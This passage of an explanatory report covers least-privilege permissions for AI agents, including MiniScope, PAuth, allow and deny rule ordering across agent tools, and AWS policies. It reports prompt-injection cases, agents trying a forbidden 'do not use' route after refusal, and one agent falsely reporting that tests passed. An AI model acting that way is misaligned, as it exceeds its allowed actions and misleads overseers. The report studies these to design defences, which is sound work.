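The 99% figure probably overstates the models' ability, because every option on the list was sufficient. An agent that writes its own request can ask for too little or name a permission that does not exist.

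### MiniScope: computing scopes from a plan

Ordinary software can choose the scopes instead. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, describe a system for assistants that connect to services such as Gmail and Slack through OAuth, a standard by which a user gives an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. It works in five steps:

1. MiniScope takes from each service's documentation the methods that each scope authorises. It places one scope below another if its methods are a subset of the other's.
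2. The agent submits a plan that lists the tool calls it intends to make.
3. A solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers every call in the plan.
4. The user approves or refuses any scope that the agent does not already hold.
5. MiniScope checks each call against the approved scopes and only then attaches the user's real credential, which the agent never sees.

The third step is an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables take whole-number values. For each scope v, the variable x(v) is 1 if the solver selects the scope and 0 if it does not. The solver minimises

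Σ cost(v) · x(v)

on the condition that, for every call in the plan, at least one selected scope authorises it. The cost of a scope is the number of methods it authorises. When the user has already granted some scopes, the solver fixes their variables at 1 and looks for the cheapest addition.

Zhu and colleagues build the scope hierarchy from lists of methods because scope names can mislead. In Google Calendar, "events.readonly" sounds broader than "events.public.readonly", but it authorises fewer methods. Zhu and colleagues use a solver because 24 of Calendar's 37 methods fall under more than one branch of the hierarchy, so picking the narrowest scope for each call separately can grant more access overall than using one scope that covers several calls.

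The cost formula also adds up the methods of each selected scope, so it counts a method twice if two of those scopes share it. Suppose two scopes authorise four methods each and have three in common. Together they cover five methods, but their cost is eight. A third scope that authorises those five and two more costs only seven, so the solver selects it, even though the two extra methods mean it is not minimal under Xu's definition. Zhu and colleagues allow other cost models, and one that counted the methods in the union would avoid this problem. The solver would still choose between competing minimal grants by size alone, so in the BigQuery example it would always select the scope with more power to change data.

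To evaluate MiniScope, Zhu and colleagues generated requests for ten real applications and asked five language models to choose scopes for the same plans as MiniScope's solver. The commercial models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the solver 70% to 83% of the time, and two open models matched it 20% to 34% of the time. These models are now old. The test also counted any sufficient answer that scored worse than the solver's as over-privileged, including answers that were minimal by Xu's definition. The commercial models' mistakes were often small. On average, GPT-5's scopes authorised 3% to 12% more methods than the solver's. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the running time, while asking GPT-5 could take longer than the task.

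Zhu and colleagues also used the solver to audit the connectors through which ChatGPT and Claude reached users' accounts in late 2025. Six of them requested more permissions than their listed functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, offered only to read mail, but it requested permissions covering 50 methods, including deletion, when permissions covering 32 would have been enough.

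MiniScope's main limitation is that it finds scopes for the agent's plan, and the plan may be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and the solver correctly determines that the plan now needs full access to the mailbox. The only safeguard left is the user, who has to notice that a reply should not require full access. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, a user who always chose "Always allow" soon had no permissions left to approve. MiniScope also cannot stop an agent from misusing a scope it already has, for example by sending a message to the wrong person.

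### PAuth: authorising the operations in a request

A scope for bank transfers lets an agent send any amount to anyone. If a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, T contains one transfer and A(F) contains every transfer the bank could make. The bank cannot offer a separate scope for each amount and recipient, and sometimes the amount is unknown until another service supplies a figure. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes PAuth, a system in which the user's request itself serves as the grant.

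In their main example, a user wants to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. The process runs as follows:

1. The user signs the text of the request, so that the agent cannot alter it, and the agent forwards it to both banks.
2. A language model at each bank translates the request into a short program in a restricted language. Conventional software then extracts from the program a description of each call that the bank should expect, which Sharma and colleagues call a slice. Chase's slice is a transfer to the Citi card of the Citi balance divided by four, on the condition that the balance exceeds 1,000.
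3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in what the paper calls an envelope, a signed record of the value and the computation that produced it.
4. The agent asks Chase for the transfer and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies Citi's signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000, calculates 1,200 / 4 = 300 and accepts a transfer of $300 to that card.

Without further approval, the agent can do only what the task requires. If a prompt injection leads it to request $301 or name another recipient, Chase asks the user to approve that exact transfer.

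Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on AuthBench, their own benchmark of 100 tasks in banking, messaging, travel, office work and shopping. They also wrote 634 calls that departed from those tasks by changing an amount or recipient, using a tool the task did not need, or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 and referred them to the user. As originally worded, 71 of the 100 tasks ran without an approval prompt. The other 29 left out a detail or told the agent to look for it in a file. One asked the agent to update a rent payment without giving the new amount. After Sharma and colleagues added the missing details to those requests, all 100 tasks ran without a prompt.

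These results show that the checking works when the request is precise and the translation is correct, but the 634 calls included no attacks on either condition. Surapani and colleagues object that requests can be ambiguous and that an attacker who influences the wording can obtain a broader slice than the user intended. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem and include the user's careful review of each request among PAuth's trust assumptions. That review can be demanding. When a request refers to a file, the agent may rewrite the request with the value from the file filled in and highlighted. A user who doesn't notice that the value is an attacker's address will sign the request.

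PAuth refuses any call that no slice matches, so a translation error that produces a faulty program will usually block legitimate work and lead to an extra prompt. The error would let an attack through only if it happened to produce the attacker's own amount or account number.

PAuth is a poor fit for the test-fixing agent. "Fix the failing test" does not determine which lines the agent should write, and PAuth represents anything a model has to make up as a placeholder that matches no actual value, so every edit would need approval. The slices also cannot contain open-ended loops, but the number of test runs a repair will take is not known in advance. The method suits payments and bookings, where a user can fully state the desired result beforehand. Each service also has to see the full text of the request and needs a language model, or a trusted intermediary that runs one.

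### Choosing permissions before issuing credentials

A coarser method is to leave the services unchanged and decide at the start of each task which credentials the agent receives. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tests a version that grants a permission only if it passes three checks. The department's role must allow it, a classifier that reads the task description must predict that the task needs it, and granting it must not create a forbidden combination of permissions, such as reading a database and sending web requests.

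The classifier is a small language model with 355 million parameters. Noyan trained it on 500 task descriptions from an invented company with six departments and tested it on 100 more. Each description had a label listing the minimum permissions the task needed, out of 15. Noyan weighted each permission by risk, from 1 to 3, so that an agent with all 15 had a score of 31. The role limits alone removed 27.9% of that score on average, and adding the classifier raised the reduction to 84.4%. At least in this company, most of the excess in role-based access came from permissions that a department needed for some tasks but not for the current one.

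The reduction left 23% of the test tasks without at least one permission they needed. The 84.4% figure counts those losses as improvements, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. Before the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for practical use. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lose a needed permission, and precision (roughly, the share of granted permissions that were necessary) had to be at least 0.90. No version of the classifier met both conditions. At the same confidence thresholds, Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model given six examples, withheld a needed permission in 11% of tasks and granted a needless one in 42%, compared with 21% and 23% for the small classifier.

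Redefining the permissions might help more than improving the classifier. The permission to read databases alone accounted for 34% of the risk-weighted excess, because it covered both harmless and confidential data. Noyan proposes splitting it by the sensitivity of the data.

The rules against combining permissions added nothing when the classifier was working. When it wasn't, they reduced the risk scores of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6% but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Many of these tasks needed only one permission of a forbidden pair, but the department's role included both, and the rule removed the one the task needed. Noyan concludes that such rules should take effect when the agent tries to use the second permission after using the first.

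An attacker may also be able to influence the task description, and Noyan expects the classifier to grant too much when that happens. The experiments included only legitimate tasks, so they don't show how easily the classifier can be fooled. The shop would face this risk if its agent took task descriptions from bug reports that customers can write.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) presents CapScope, a system for coding agents in which a model predicts the permissions a task needs before it sees any repository text or tool output. The host software then sets these permissions as the upper limit for the whole task, including any sub-agents. If the code contains a hostile comment, the agent reads it too late for it to raise that limit. But a model that has not seen the code may fail to predict which files a repair will involve.

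### Drafting file permissions for a coding agent

On a developer's machine, least privilege means granting access only to the individual files and programs a task needs, but a coding task seldom names them all. In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can work them out. Their benchmark, AuthBench, has 120 command-line tasks and is unrelated to the PAuth benchmark of the same name. For each task, the model sees the instruction and the environment and writes a policy listing the files the agent may read, write or execute. People reviewed the reference permissions, and programs test whether the task can be completed and whether an attack succeeds under the model's policy.

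Frontier models often wrote policies that left out permissions a later step required and also granted access that was unused or sensitive. Just telling a model to be stricter or more generous therefore can't fix its policies, since a stricter policy would block more of the work and a more generous one would expose more files. Giving the models more time to reason did not solve the problem either. It made each model more consistent in its own tendency, so some reliably wrote broad policies that exposed sensitive files and others reliably wrote tight ones that broke the task.

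Yan and colleagues suspected that the models were struggling because they had to find every necessary permission and reject every unnecessary one in a single pass, so the researchers split the work into two steps. The model first simulates the task from start to finish and writes a policy broad enough to cover every step. It then checks whether the task needs each entry and how sensitive that entry is. This raised the success rate on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had tended to grant too little, and it reduced the success rate of attacks for every model tested.

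A person can draft a grant in the same order. For the test-fixing agent, they first trace one repair from start to finish and list the files each step uses. The test command starts a JavaScript runtime, which reads the project's configuration and installed libraries and writes temporary files to a cache. Git reads its own settings and records the change. Someone who drafted the grant only from the words "fix the failing test" would probably forget the cache, and the first test run would fail.

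In the second pass, the company checks whether any step of the task needs each entry in the draft. Suppose the draft allows the agent to read the whole project folder because the configuration files are there. The folder also contains a file with the password for a staging database, which none of the front-end tests use. The company can replace that entry with the files and subfolders that the test command reads, so that the agent can't read the password.

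The smallest grant for a task depends partly on the agent. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that two agents may solve the same task in different ways and so need different permissions. One might change a file with an editing tool, while another writes and runs a short script. If the shop replaces its coding agent or the model behind it, it should therefore repeat both passes.

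## Choosing between lists of allowed and of forbidden actions

Once the company knows what a repair needs, it has to write rules that software can check. An allow list contains the actions the agent may take, and a deny list contains those it may not. Most agent software accepts both at once, so whoever writes the rules has to know what happens to a call that matches neither list, and which rule applies to a call that matches several.

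### Allow, ask and deny

Before a harness carries out a tool call, it checks the call against the company's rules. It then allows the call, denies it and returns an error to the model, or asks for approval and waits until a person or an automated reviewer decides. In Claude Code, a rule consists of an outcome (allow, deny or ask), the name of a tool and, optionally, a pattern that the call must match. For example, the pattern "git log *" matches shell commands that begin with "git log", because the asterisk stands for any text. The harness applies these rules to every tool call the model generates, whereas an instruction in the prompt only influences which calls it generates.

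The default outcome for calls that match no rule determines which kind of list the company has in practice. If the harness refuses unmatched calls, the agent can do only what the allow rules name. If the harness runs them, only the deny rules restrain the agent, however many allow rules there are. In Docker Agent, a setting called the safety mode determines the default, according to Docker's guide *Permissions*. The software labels each call safe, destructive or unknown. In restricted mode, it runs unmatched calls labelled safe and refuses the others. In autonomous mode, it runs every unmatched call. Two more modes ask about some or all of them. Changing the mode can therefore make the same file of rules work as a deny list instead of much like an allow list.

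A rule can also set the default. According to the *Permissions* guide for OpenCode, a coding agent, the software asks for approval of any call that no rule matches. But every OpenCode agent starts with a rule that allows all actions on all resources, so every call matches a rule. A custom agent with no further rules can do anything without approval except read certain files that contain environment settings.

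An agent can ask for approval only when somebody is there to answer. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a catalogue of design decisions drawn mostly from building one harness, Joshi (2026) recommends that an unattended run immediately refuse every action that would otherwise need approval. If the shop's agent repairs failed tests unattended at night, each ask rule then works as a deny rule.

### One push under four rule orders

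Suppose the shop writes two rules, one that allows every git command and one that requires approval before a git push. If the agent repairs a test and calls the shell tool to push its branch, both rules match.

Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match. No deny rule matches the push, but the ask rule does, so Claude Code shows a prompt and never reaches the allow rule. According to Anthropic, a rule's specificity doesn't affect this order.

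Docker Agent checks deny rules first, then allow rules, then ask rules. No deny rule matches the push here either, but the allow rule does, so the push runs without a prompt. Docker advises users who want a prompt to narrow the allow rule. The shop could replace "every git command" with the few it wants to run freely, such as those that show or commit changes, and the ask rule would then match the push. However, the safety mode takes precedence over an ask rule in the agent's configuration file, so in autonomous mode the push would still run without a prompt.

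Other products settle the conflict differently. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, which covers the commands that Codex may run outside its sandbox, Codex applies the strictest matching rule. OpenCode applies the last matching rule in the file.

| Software | Which matching rule applies | What happens to the push |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Deny, then ask, then allow | A prompt appears |
| Docker Agent | Deny, then allow, then ask | The push runs |
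| Codex command rules | The strictest | A prompt appears |
| OpenCode | The last in the file | A prompt appears if the ask rule comes after the allow rule; otherwise the push runs |

A team that moved from Claude Code to Docker Agent and translated its rules line by line would lose the permission prompt without seeing an error. The simplest protection is to test a call that matches two rules before relying on either. For such tests, Codex lets users attach examples of commands that a rule should and should not match, and checks them when it loads the file.

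The order in which a tool applies its rules also determines whether an exception is possible. In Claude Code, if a company denies every command of the AWS command-line program but allows the one that lists stored files, the agent still can't list the files, because Claude Code checks deny rules first. The company has to narrow the deny rule instead. OpenCode permits the exception if it comes after the deny rule in the file. This is convenient for the person writing the rules, but a line added later can allow something the company blocked on purpose.

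Joshi favours the firmer arrangement, in which the harness decides refusals before anything else and no later step can turn a refusal into permission. Tests of Joshi's own harness confirmed that later steps could not undo a refusal. However, the harness did not always decide refusals first, so a builder can write the order down and still get it wrong in the code.

### Cloud access policies

Cloud providers settled the same questions for people and programs before agents arrived. In Amazon's cloud, AWS, an account can do nothing until a policy allows it. AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* distinguishes an implicit denial, where no policy mentions the request, from an explicit denial, where a policy forbids it.

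The guide's example is a policy for IAM, the AWS service that manages identities and permissions. The policy allows actions whose names begin with Get or List, and denies actions whose names end in Report. A request to list users succeeds. A request to create a policy matches neither statement, so it fails. A request to get an access report matches both but fails because a deny overrides any allow.

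Suppose someone later attaches a second policy that allows both creating policies and generating reports. The account can now create policies, but it still can't generate reports. If A₁, A₂ and so on are the sets of actions that the account's policies allow, and D₁, D₂ and so on are the sets they deny, then

Permitted = (A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ …) − (D₁ ∪ D₂ ∪ …)

A new allow statement can expand the combined set of allowed actions, but it cannot remove anything from the combined set of forbidden ones. The order of the statements has no effect. An action is therefore implicitly denied if nobody has granted it yet, whereas an explicitly denied action stays blocked, whatever grants are added, until someone removes the ban.

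Larger organisations can also set limits for many accounts at once through service control policies. As AWS's *SCP evaluation* explains, the organisation arranges its accounts in a tree, with groups of accounts below a common root. These policies permit an action in an account only if every level from the root down to that account allows it and no level denies it:

Permitted = (Allow(root) ∩ Allow(group) ∩ Allow(account)) − (Deny(root) ∪ Deny(group) ∪ Deny(account))

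If the root denies file storage, accounts in a group below it cannot use file storage even if the group allows it. AWS creates every level with a default policy that allows everything. An organisation that adds only deny statements is therefore using a deny list at this layer. To get an allow list, it has to replace the default policy with one that names the services it wants to allow.

### What happens when the author forgets an entry

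The principle of fail-safe defaults favours allow lists because a missing permission comes to light sooner than a missing ban.

Suppose a job needs 40 different actions, and the agent's tools could also perform 200 harmful ones. Whoever writes the rules remembers 90% of the actions that belong on their list, whether it is a list of allowed or of forbidden actions. Each needed action comes up in one run out of ten, and if it is missing from the allowed list, the rule writer adds it as soon as the agent is refused.

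| | Allow list | Deny list |
|---|---|---|
| Entries the author remembers | 36 of 40 needed actions | 180 of 200 harmful actions |
| Needed actions refused at first | 4 | 0 |
| Harmful actions permitted at first | 0 | 20 |
| Expected gaps left after 30 runs | About 0.2 | 20 |

Each missing action has a 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, chance of not coming up in 30 runs, so an average of 0.17 of the allow list's four gaps remain. All 20 of the deny list's gaps remain, because ordinary repairs never require a harmful action and so don't expose the ones the list omits. To leave just one gap, the deny list's author would have to remember 199 of the 200 harmful actions. If a software update then adds ten more harmful actions, the deny list has eleven gaps, while the allow list blocks all ten new actions because they aren't on it.

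In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) examined 1,709 public deny lists for agents that run shell commands and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% were incomplete.

The example overstates the benefits of allow lists because it assumes that each entry permits exactly one action and that no action is both necessary and harmful. The second assumption fails for the test-fixing agent, which needs to push code. The same call can deliver a good repair or a malicious one, and neither kind of list can distinguish them.

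Massacci, a security researcher at the University of Trento, raises a more basic objection. The argument for default deny assumes that refusing access is safe, and he points out that this assumption may be false. It holds for the shop, where a refused push leaves a test failing, as it was before. It might not hold for an agent that moves customer records between two databases. If the agent can delete from the old database but the list's author forgot to let it write to the new one, a refusal halfway through could lose records. The remedy is to rehearse the whole job on copies before the agent touches real data, because the first refusal may come after records have been deleted.

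Experiments with prompt injection also favour allow lists. Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, had a language model plan each task and list the tools it would need. The model saw only the instructions, the user's request and the catalogue of tools, so text an attacker planted elsewhere could not add to the list. In one case, a user asked who else was attending a calendar event, and the event's description contained a hidden instruction to send an email. The list held only calendar and contact lookups, so a check against it blocked the email.

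Shavit applied these lists to old recordings of an agent working on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, messaging, travel and banking tasks with prompt injections planted in the material. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 45.7% of the attacked runs. The full check, which also limited the arguments and the order of steps, would have reduced this to 3.3%, but it flagged at least one call in 40% of ordinary tasks, so strict limits can mean lost work. Most of the security came from the simplest part of the system, the list of tools.

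These figures are better for comparing kinds of list than for estimating today's risk. The recordings came from a model released in May 2024, and Shavit, who works for the security company Silverfort, assumed that an agent would not try another route after a refusal. In a small live trial with a current agent, none of the attacks succeeded even without a defence, so the trial could not show whether the lists helped.

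Shavit also tried letting the agent read the user's own data without any check, reasoning that a hijacked agent does no harm by reading data until it writes or sends something. With this exemption, the tool list and argument limits blocked 8.8% of ordinary tasks and let 4.3% of attacks succeed. The shop could not use this exemption for its repositories because the company has decided that reading payment code is itself a harm.

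### What deny lists do well

An allow list requires someone to know in advance which actions a job will need. A developer who asks an agent to find out why the shop's pages load slowly cannot say which programs it will need to run. Under a strict list, the agent would have to stop and ask for approval at every new step, and people who see too many prompts stop reading them. For open-ended work, a short deny list inside a sandbox may be the only arrangement people will keep using.

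Deny lists are also easier to maintain. AWS notes that, unlike an allow list, a deny list does not have to be updated when the provider adds a service. However, this means accounts can use the new service before anyone has considered whether they should.

A deny entry is the natural way to make a firm exception to a broad permission. OpenAI gives the example of a Codex permission profile (a named set of file and network rules) that lets the agent write anywhere in a project but denies access to files whose names end in ".env", where developers often keep passwords. Listing every other file instead would take far longer, and the list would be out of date as soon as a new file was added. The exception is reliable because the author knows exactly what to protect and doesn't have to foresee every way an agent might cause harm.

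Bans for a whole organisation work on the same principle. A company may want to guarantee that no agent deploys, whatever permissions individual teams grant later. In Claude Code, no project file, personal setting or command-line option can override a deny rule in the administrators' managed settings. OpenCode applies separate organisation policies after all other rules, and these can turn an allow or an ask into a refusal but can never grant permission.

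In a Codex permission profile, an allow rule can override a deny rule if it names a more specific path. Deny takes precedence only when both rules name the same path. For example, if a profile denies access to a user's documents folder but allows writing in one subfolder, the agent can still write in that subfolder. This is useful when the profile's author intends the exception, but denying the broader folder is not enough for a ban that has to survive later changes, because a later edit could allow a path inside it.

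The strength of a deny rule also depends on what it names. If a Claude Code rule denies a whole tool, the software removes the tool from the model's list, so the model cannot call it. If the rule denies a pattern of command text, it blocks the form of the command the model usually writes. Anthropic says that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program. It can stop an honest mistake, because a confused agent tends to write the command in the usual way. A company worried about prompt injection needs a limit that does not depend on the wording of the command.

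### An allow list is as narrow as its broadest entry

A grant's authority footprint is the union of everything its entries permit, so one careless entry can make the whole grant too broad, however narrow the others are. Suppose that 35 of the 36 entries in the invented example each permit a single action, but the last is a wildcard that also covers 50 of the harmful actions. The allow list then permits 50 harmful actions, more than twice as many as the deny list did. If the company uses both lists, and the deny list names 90% of those 50, only five remain permitted. Deny rules are most useful alongside a broad allow entry that the company cannot narrow.

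*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives a real example of such an entry, a scope named "repo" on an older type of access token for the code host. Signing in with such a token gives the agent roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work in any repository open to that user. A developer at the shop who supplied such a token would give the agent access to the payments repository, even if every other entry in the grant named only the front end.

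Wildcards in command rules have the same effect. In Claude Code, the pattern "git log *" allows one kind of git command, while "git *" allows all of them, including "git push". The software catches some of the worst cases. It ignores an allow rule whose wildcard covers every tool, although it accepts such a deny rule. It also warns at start-up about an allow rule with a wildcard before the word that determines what the program does.

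No pattern can narrow the entry for the test command on the shop's list, because that command runs whatever code the tests contain. The shop has to limit the process itself by sandboxing it and restricting the credentials it can reach.

Allow lists also grow as people use them. When someone approves a call and chooses not to see the prompt again, the harness saves a new allow rule. Joshi distinguishes three widths for this rule: the exact command, a prefix that covers similar commands, and the whole tool. The exact command is safest but leads to more prompts. OpenCode's guide describes a user who approves one form of the command that shows a repository's state and so saves a rule for all its forms. That is harmless for a command that only reads, but an equally broad rule for a program with many functions could permit far more than the user saw. Joshi recommends that the harness show what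 a rule will cover before saving it, and keep the rule in a file that the model cannot write to. The account's owner should review these saved rules along with the ones the company wrote.

### Listing resources instead of commands

A command rule checks the text of a request, but many differently worded requests can have the same effect. A resource rule specifies what the company wants to protect or share, such as a folder, a repository or a website. The shop has only three repositories, but its agent could write an unlimited number of commands. The rule "write only in the front-end folder" also still holds when the agent switches from an editing tool to a script, as long as the check covers both.

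Anthropic describes patterns that try to restrict a command's arguments as fragile. To control which websites an agent can reach, it suggests denying the usual command-line download programs, giving the agent a page-fetching tool limited to a list of permitted domains, and backing this up with network limits in the sandbox. In Codex permission profiles, every rule applies to a resource. Each path is open for reading, open for writing or closed, and each domain is allowed or denied. If a profile has domain rules but none of them allows a domain, Codex blocks network requests.

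Some command rules are unavoidable, and for these Joshi recommends reading each command in two ways. The harness should approve a command without a prompt only if it interprets the command exactly as the shell will. It should refuse any command that, read loosely, contains anything resembling a forbidden action. A single reading isn't enough, because one exact enough to approve commands safely will miss some that should be refused. Joshi's own harness does not yet meet the standard for approval in every case.

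Claude Code similarly runs a line containing several commands without a prompt only if every command qualifies, but a deny rule blocks the line if any command matches. For symbolic links, which are files that point to other files, an allow rule for a folder applies only if it covers both the link and the file it points to, while a deny rule applies if it covers either. Codex splits a simple line of joined commands into its parts and applies the strictest result to the whole line. If a script is too complex to split safely, Codex applies the rules to it as one command.

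A list of whole tools has the opposite weakness to a list of command patterns, because it ignores what each call contains. *NOMOS* (2026) tested several defences on one AgentDojo suite, including the benchmark's own filter, which chooses the agent's tools for each task. The filter reduced the attack success rate from 46.5% to 11.8%, but it also removed tools the agent needed, so the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 79.2% to 58.3%. A gate that checked the content of each call against a written policy let no attacks through and reduced task completion by only 8.3 percentage points.

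However, it is uncertain how much ordinary work is lost by filtering tools. When Shavit scored the same filter on other recordings, it lost no ordinary work and let 6.5% of attacks succeed. *NOMOS* measured the large loss in only 48 attack-free runs with one model, so it may not be typical. Still, a tool such as a bank transfer or a push can be harmless with some arguments and disastrous with others, and a rule that names only the tool has to permit both uses or neither.

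A rule that names a resource but not an action is too coarse. Permission for "the front-end repository" could cover reading it, pushing a branch or deleting it. The best entries name both the action and the resource, as AWS policies and OpenCode's rules do. For example, an entry might allow an agent to push to test-fixing branches in the front-end repository. Even then, the rule does not check the content that an allowed action sends or receives. OpenAI cautions that a permitted domain is not necessarily trustworthy.

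### A decision rule and the shop's lists

A company can choose between the lists as follows:

1. If it can list the actions and resources that the job needs, it should allow those and refuse everything else.
2. If it cannot predict the actions but knows which files, repositories and sites the work involves, it should allow only those resources and let the agent choose its actions within them.
3. In either case, it should add an explicit deny for anything that must stay forbidden after someone widens the allow list.
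4. It should use ask only for calls that a person will be available to judge.
5. It should rely on a deny list alone only where it could accept the worst that the agent might do, for example in a disposable copy of the code with no credentials and no network access.

The test-fixing agent has a known job, so the first option applies, with a few explicit bans.

| Outcome | Entries |
|---|---|
| Allow | Read and edit the front-end source and test folders; read the project configuration, the JavaScript runtime and the installed libraries; write to the test cache; run the test command; view and commit changes with git; push to front-end branches whose names begin with "test-fix/"; open pull requests in the front-end repository |
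| Deny | Any access to the payments repository; any change to the infrastructure repository; any deployment; reading the file with the staging database password; changing the files that hold the agent's own permissions |
| Everything else | Refuse, and record the refusal |

At first, the deny entries do nothing, because none of those actions is on the allow list. They matter when someone later gives the agent read access to all the company's code, or replaces the list of front-end folders with the whole project. The agent still can't access the payments repository or the password, provided that the system enforcing the rules lets deny entries override allow entries. Reading the infrastructure repository is on neither list. The agent does not need to do so now, but the company might later have a good reason to let it read a configuration file there, and should be able to allow that by adding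 one entry.

The list has no ask entries, because the agent also works at night and a developer reviews every pull request anyway. When a repair needs a newer version of a library, the request to the package registry matches no entry and fails. The account's owner finds the refusal in the log the next morning and decides whether library updates are part of this agent's job.

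## Placing the rules where they will be enforced

The shop has its lists, but it still has to decide what will enforce them. It can put a rule in the text the model reads, in the harness, in an operating-system sandbox, or in the settings of the service that owns the resource. The rule "never read payment code" works differently in each place.

Suppose the test-fixing agent runs on a shared build machine where a developer has copied the payments repository into the folder next to the front-end code. The agent could get payment code from that copy or from the original on the code-hosting service.

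| Place | What it can check | What it misses | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | Nothing; the model reads the rule along with its other text | Any call the model makes despite the rule | Anyone who can edit the instruction file |
| Harness | The tool and arguments of each call, before it runs | What a program does after it starts | The user, the project's settings files and the company's administrators |
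| Sandbox | The files and network addresses a process tries to reach | Tools that run outside the sandbox, and the reason a process opens a file | Whoever configures the harness, unless administrators lock the settings |
| Service | The account, resource and action in each request | Copies that have already left the service | The resource's administrators |

### Instructions to the model

Many coding agents read an instruction file at the start of a session. Claude Code's is called CLAUDE.md, and several other agents use AGENTS.md. This file is the only one of the four places where the company can write the rule in its own words and explain the reasons for it.

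The model then has to interpret those words. "Payment code" might mean only the payments repository, or it might include the checkout page in the front-end repository, which the agent must read to fix checkout tests. An agent that takes the broader meaning will refuse legitimate work. Even when the meaning is clear, the instruction can't stop a call the model makes by mistake or because of a prompt injection.

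Developers nevertheless write many security rules in these files. For *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (2026), Ting Yan collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files in August 2026 to find how many of their security rules Claude Code could enforce with a built-in control, such as a permission rule or sandbox setting, and no extra code. A program extracted 4,661 lines and sentences containing words such as "must", "never" or "do not". A language model classified 870 of these as security rules and found a matching control for 144 of those rules (16.6%).

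Two security practitioners then labelled a sample of 180 extracts without seeing the model's answers. Under the strict standard, a control had to cover the whole rule, including the action, its target, any condition and whose approval it needed. Only 4.4% of the rules had such a control (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 6.7%). One practitioner had first used a looser standard, which accepted any control that could target the right command, path or website. The figure under that standard was 14.3%, so the result depends mostly on how complete a match has to be.

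The controls that the model accepted and the strict standard rejected fell short in four ways:

- **Conditions.** One file said to run a publishing command only when making a release. A deny rule would block the command during releases too.
- **Content.** A permission rule can match the command that commits files, but it cannot enforce "never commit secrets", because it does not read what the files contain.
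- **Meaning or system state.** One rule let a back-end program read a certain account field but never write it. A rule about file paths cannot separate the two.
- **Data flow.** One project allowed only calls to language models to leave its network. A list of permitted sites does not express that.

The shop's rule has a matching built-in control if "payment code" means everything in one folder, but not if it means any code that handles card details, wherever it is. Developers can't easily tell from a rule's wording whether it has a matching control, and neither the file nor the agent marks the rules that do. Yan proposes that agent software show this information next to each rule.

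The study counted whether a control exists for each rule. This doesn't show whether a project is protected, because the project may enforce an unmatched rule with its own script or leave a matching control switched off. The extraction method missed about a third of the security rules in 50 files that a practitioner read in full. The files came from GitHub search results, and 58% of the repositories that contained security rules had no stars (users' bookmarks), so the percentages may not hold for large, established projects. In a second collection of files, the model found controls for 25.1% of the rules, but nobody checked those labels by hand.

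A rule that no control enforces might still work if models reliably followed it. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, November 2026) reports an October 2026 test of whether they do. Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model each worked on 12 to 20 small repositories, with and without the same 278-word rules file. Dhuri turned off the agents' approval prompts and scored the finished code with tests the agents could not see.

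Three of the agents also faced situations that tempted them to take forbidden actions. In one, the approved way to finish a job was refused, and the documentation mentioned an older route marked "do not use". A simple filter with no model in it, called the gate, blocked forbidden requests before they reached the service. Agents attempted such requests in 5 of 90 runs behind the gate, three without the rules file and two with it. All five came from OpenCode, and the gate blocked every one. In 45 runs with no gate and a neutral file of similar length, forbidden requests reached the service seven times.

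These numbers are not enough to tell whether the rules file made agents more careful. Three attempts against two is too small a difference to interpret, and because of an error, Dhuri's script never tested the rules file without the gate in these situations. The gate worked regardless of what the agents had read, but only because Dhuri could list the forbidden requests in advance.

The file also unexpectedly lowered one agent's test score. One line required agents to demand a special key from callers wherever a request might be repeated, so that a repeated payment request, for example, would not charge a customer twice. Another required them to implement exactly what the task specified. Codex CLI added the key requirement to parts of the program where the task had not mentioned it, and its score on the hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. In 11 of 36 steps, it reported that the work was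 finished and the tests passed, although the code failed more than half of the hidden tests. The other three agents followed the task, and their scores moved by less than 2.5 percentage points. Dhuri considers Codex CLI's reading defensible, so the same sentence can reasonably lead two agents to do different things.

Instructions are still useful for telling the agent which limits other software enforces, so that it wastes fewer calls on actions that will be blocked. They are also the natural place for rules that no control can express, such as "do not make a test pass by removing its checks".

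### Checks on tool calls

When the agent calls a file-reading tool, it passes the path as an argument, so the harness can refuse any path inside the payments folder. When it calls the shell tool, it passes a command, which may not name the files it will open. For example, the shop's test command could load a file from the payments folder after the harness has approved the command.

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) describes a policy language for these checks. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under stated conditions on its arguments, such as "allow the file-reading tool if the path is in the front-end folder". A rule can also specify whether, after a refusal, Progent stops the agent, asks the user, or returns an error so that the model tries something else. As in AWS policies, a forbid rule overrides any allow rule, and Progent refuses any call that no rule matches.

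As in Shavit's experiments, a language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools. It can propose changes as the agent learns more. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current policy P permits, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

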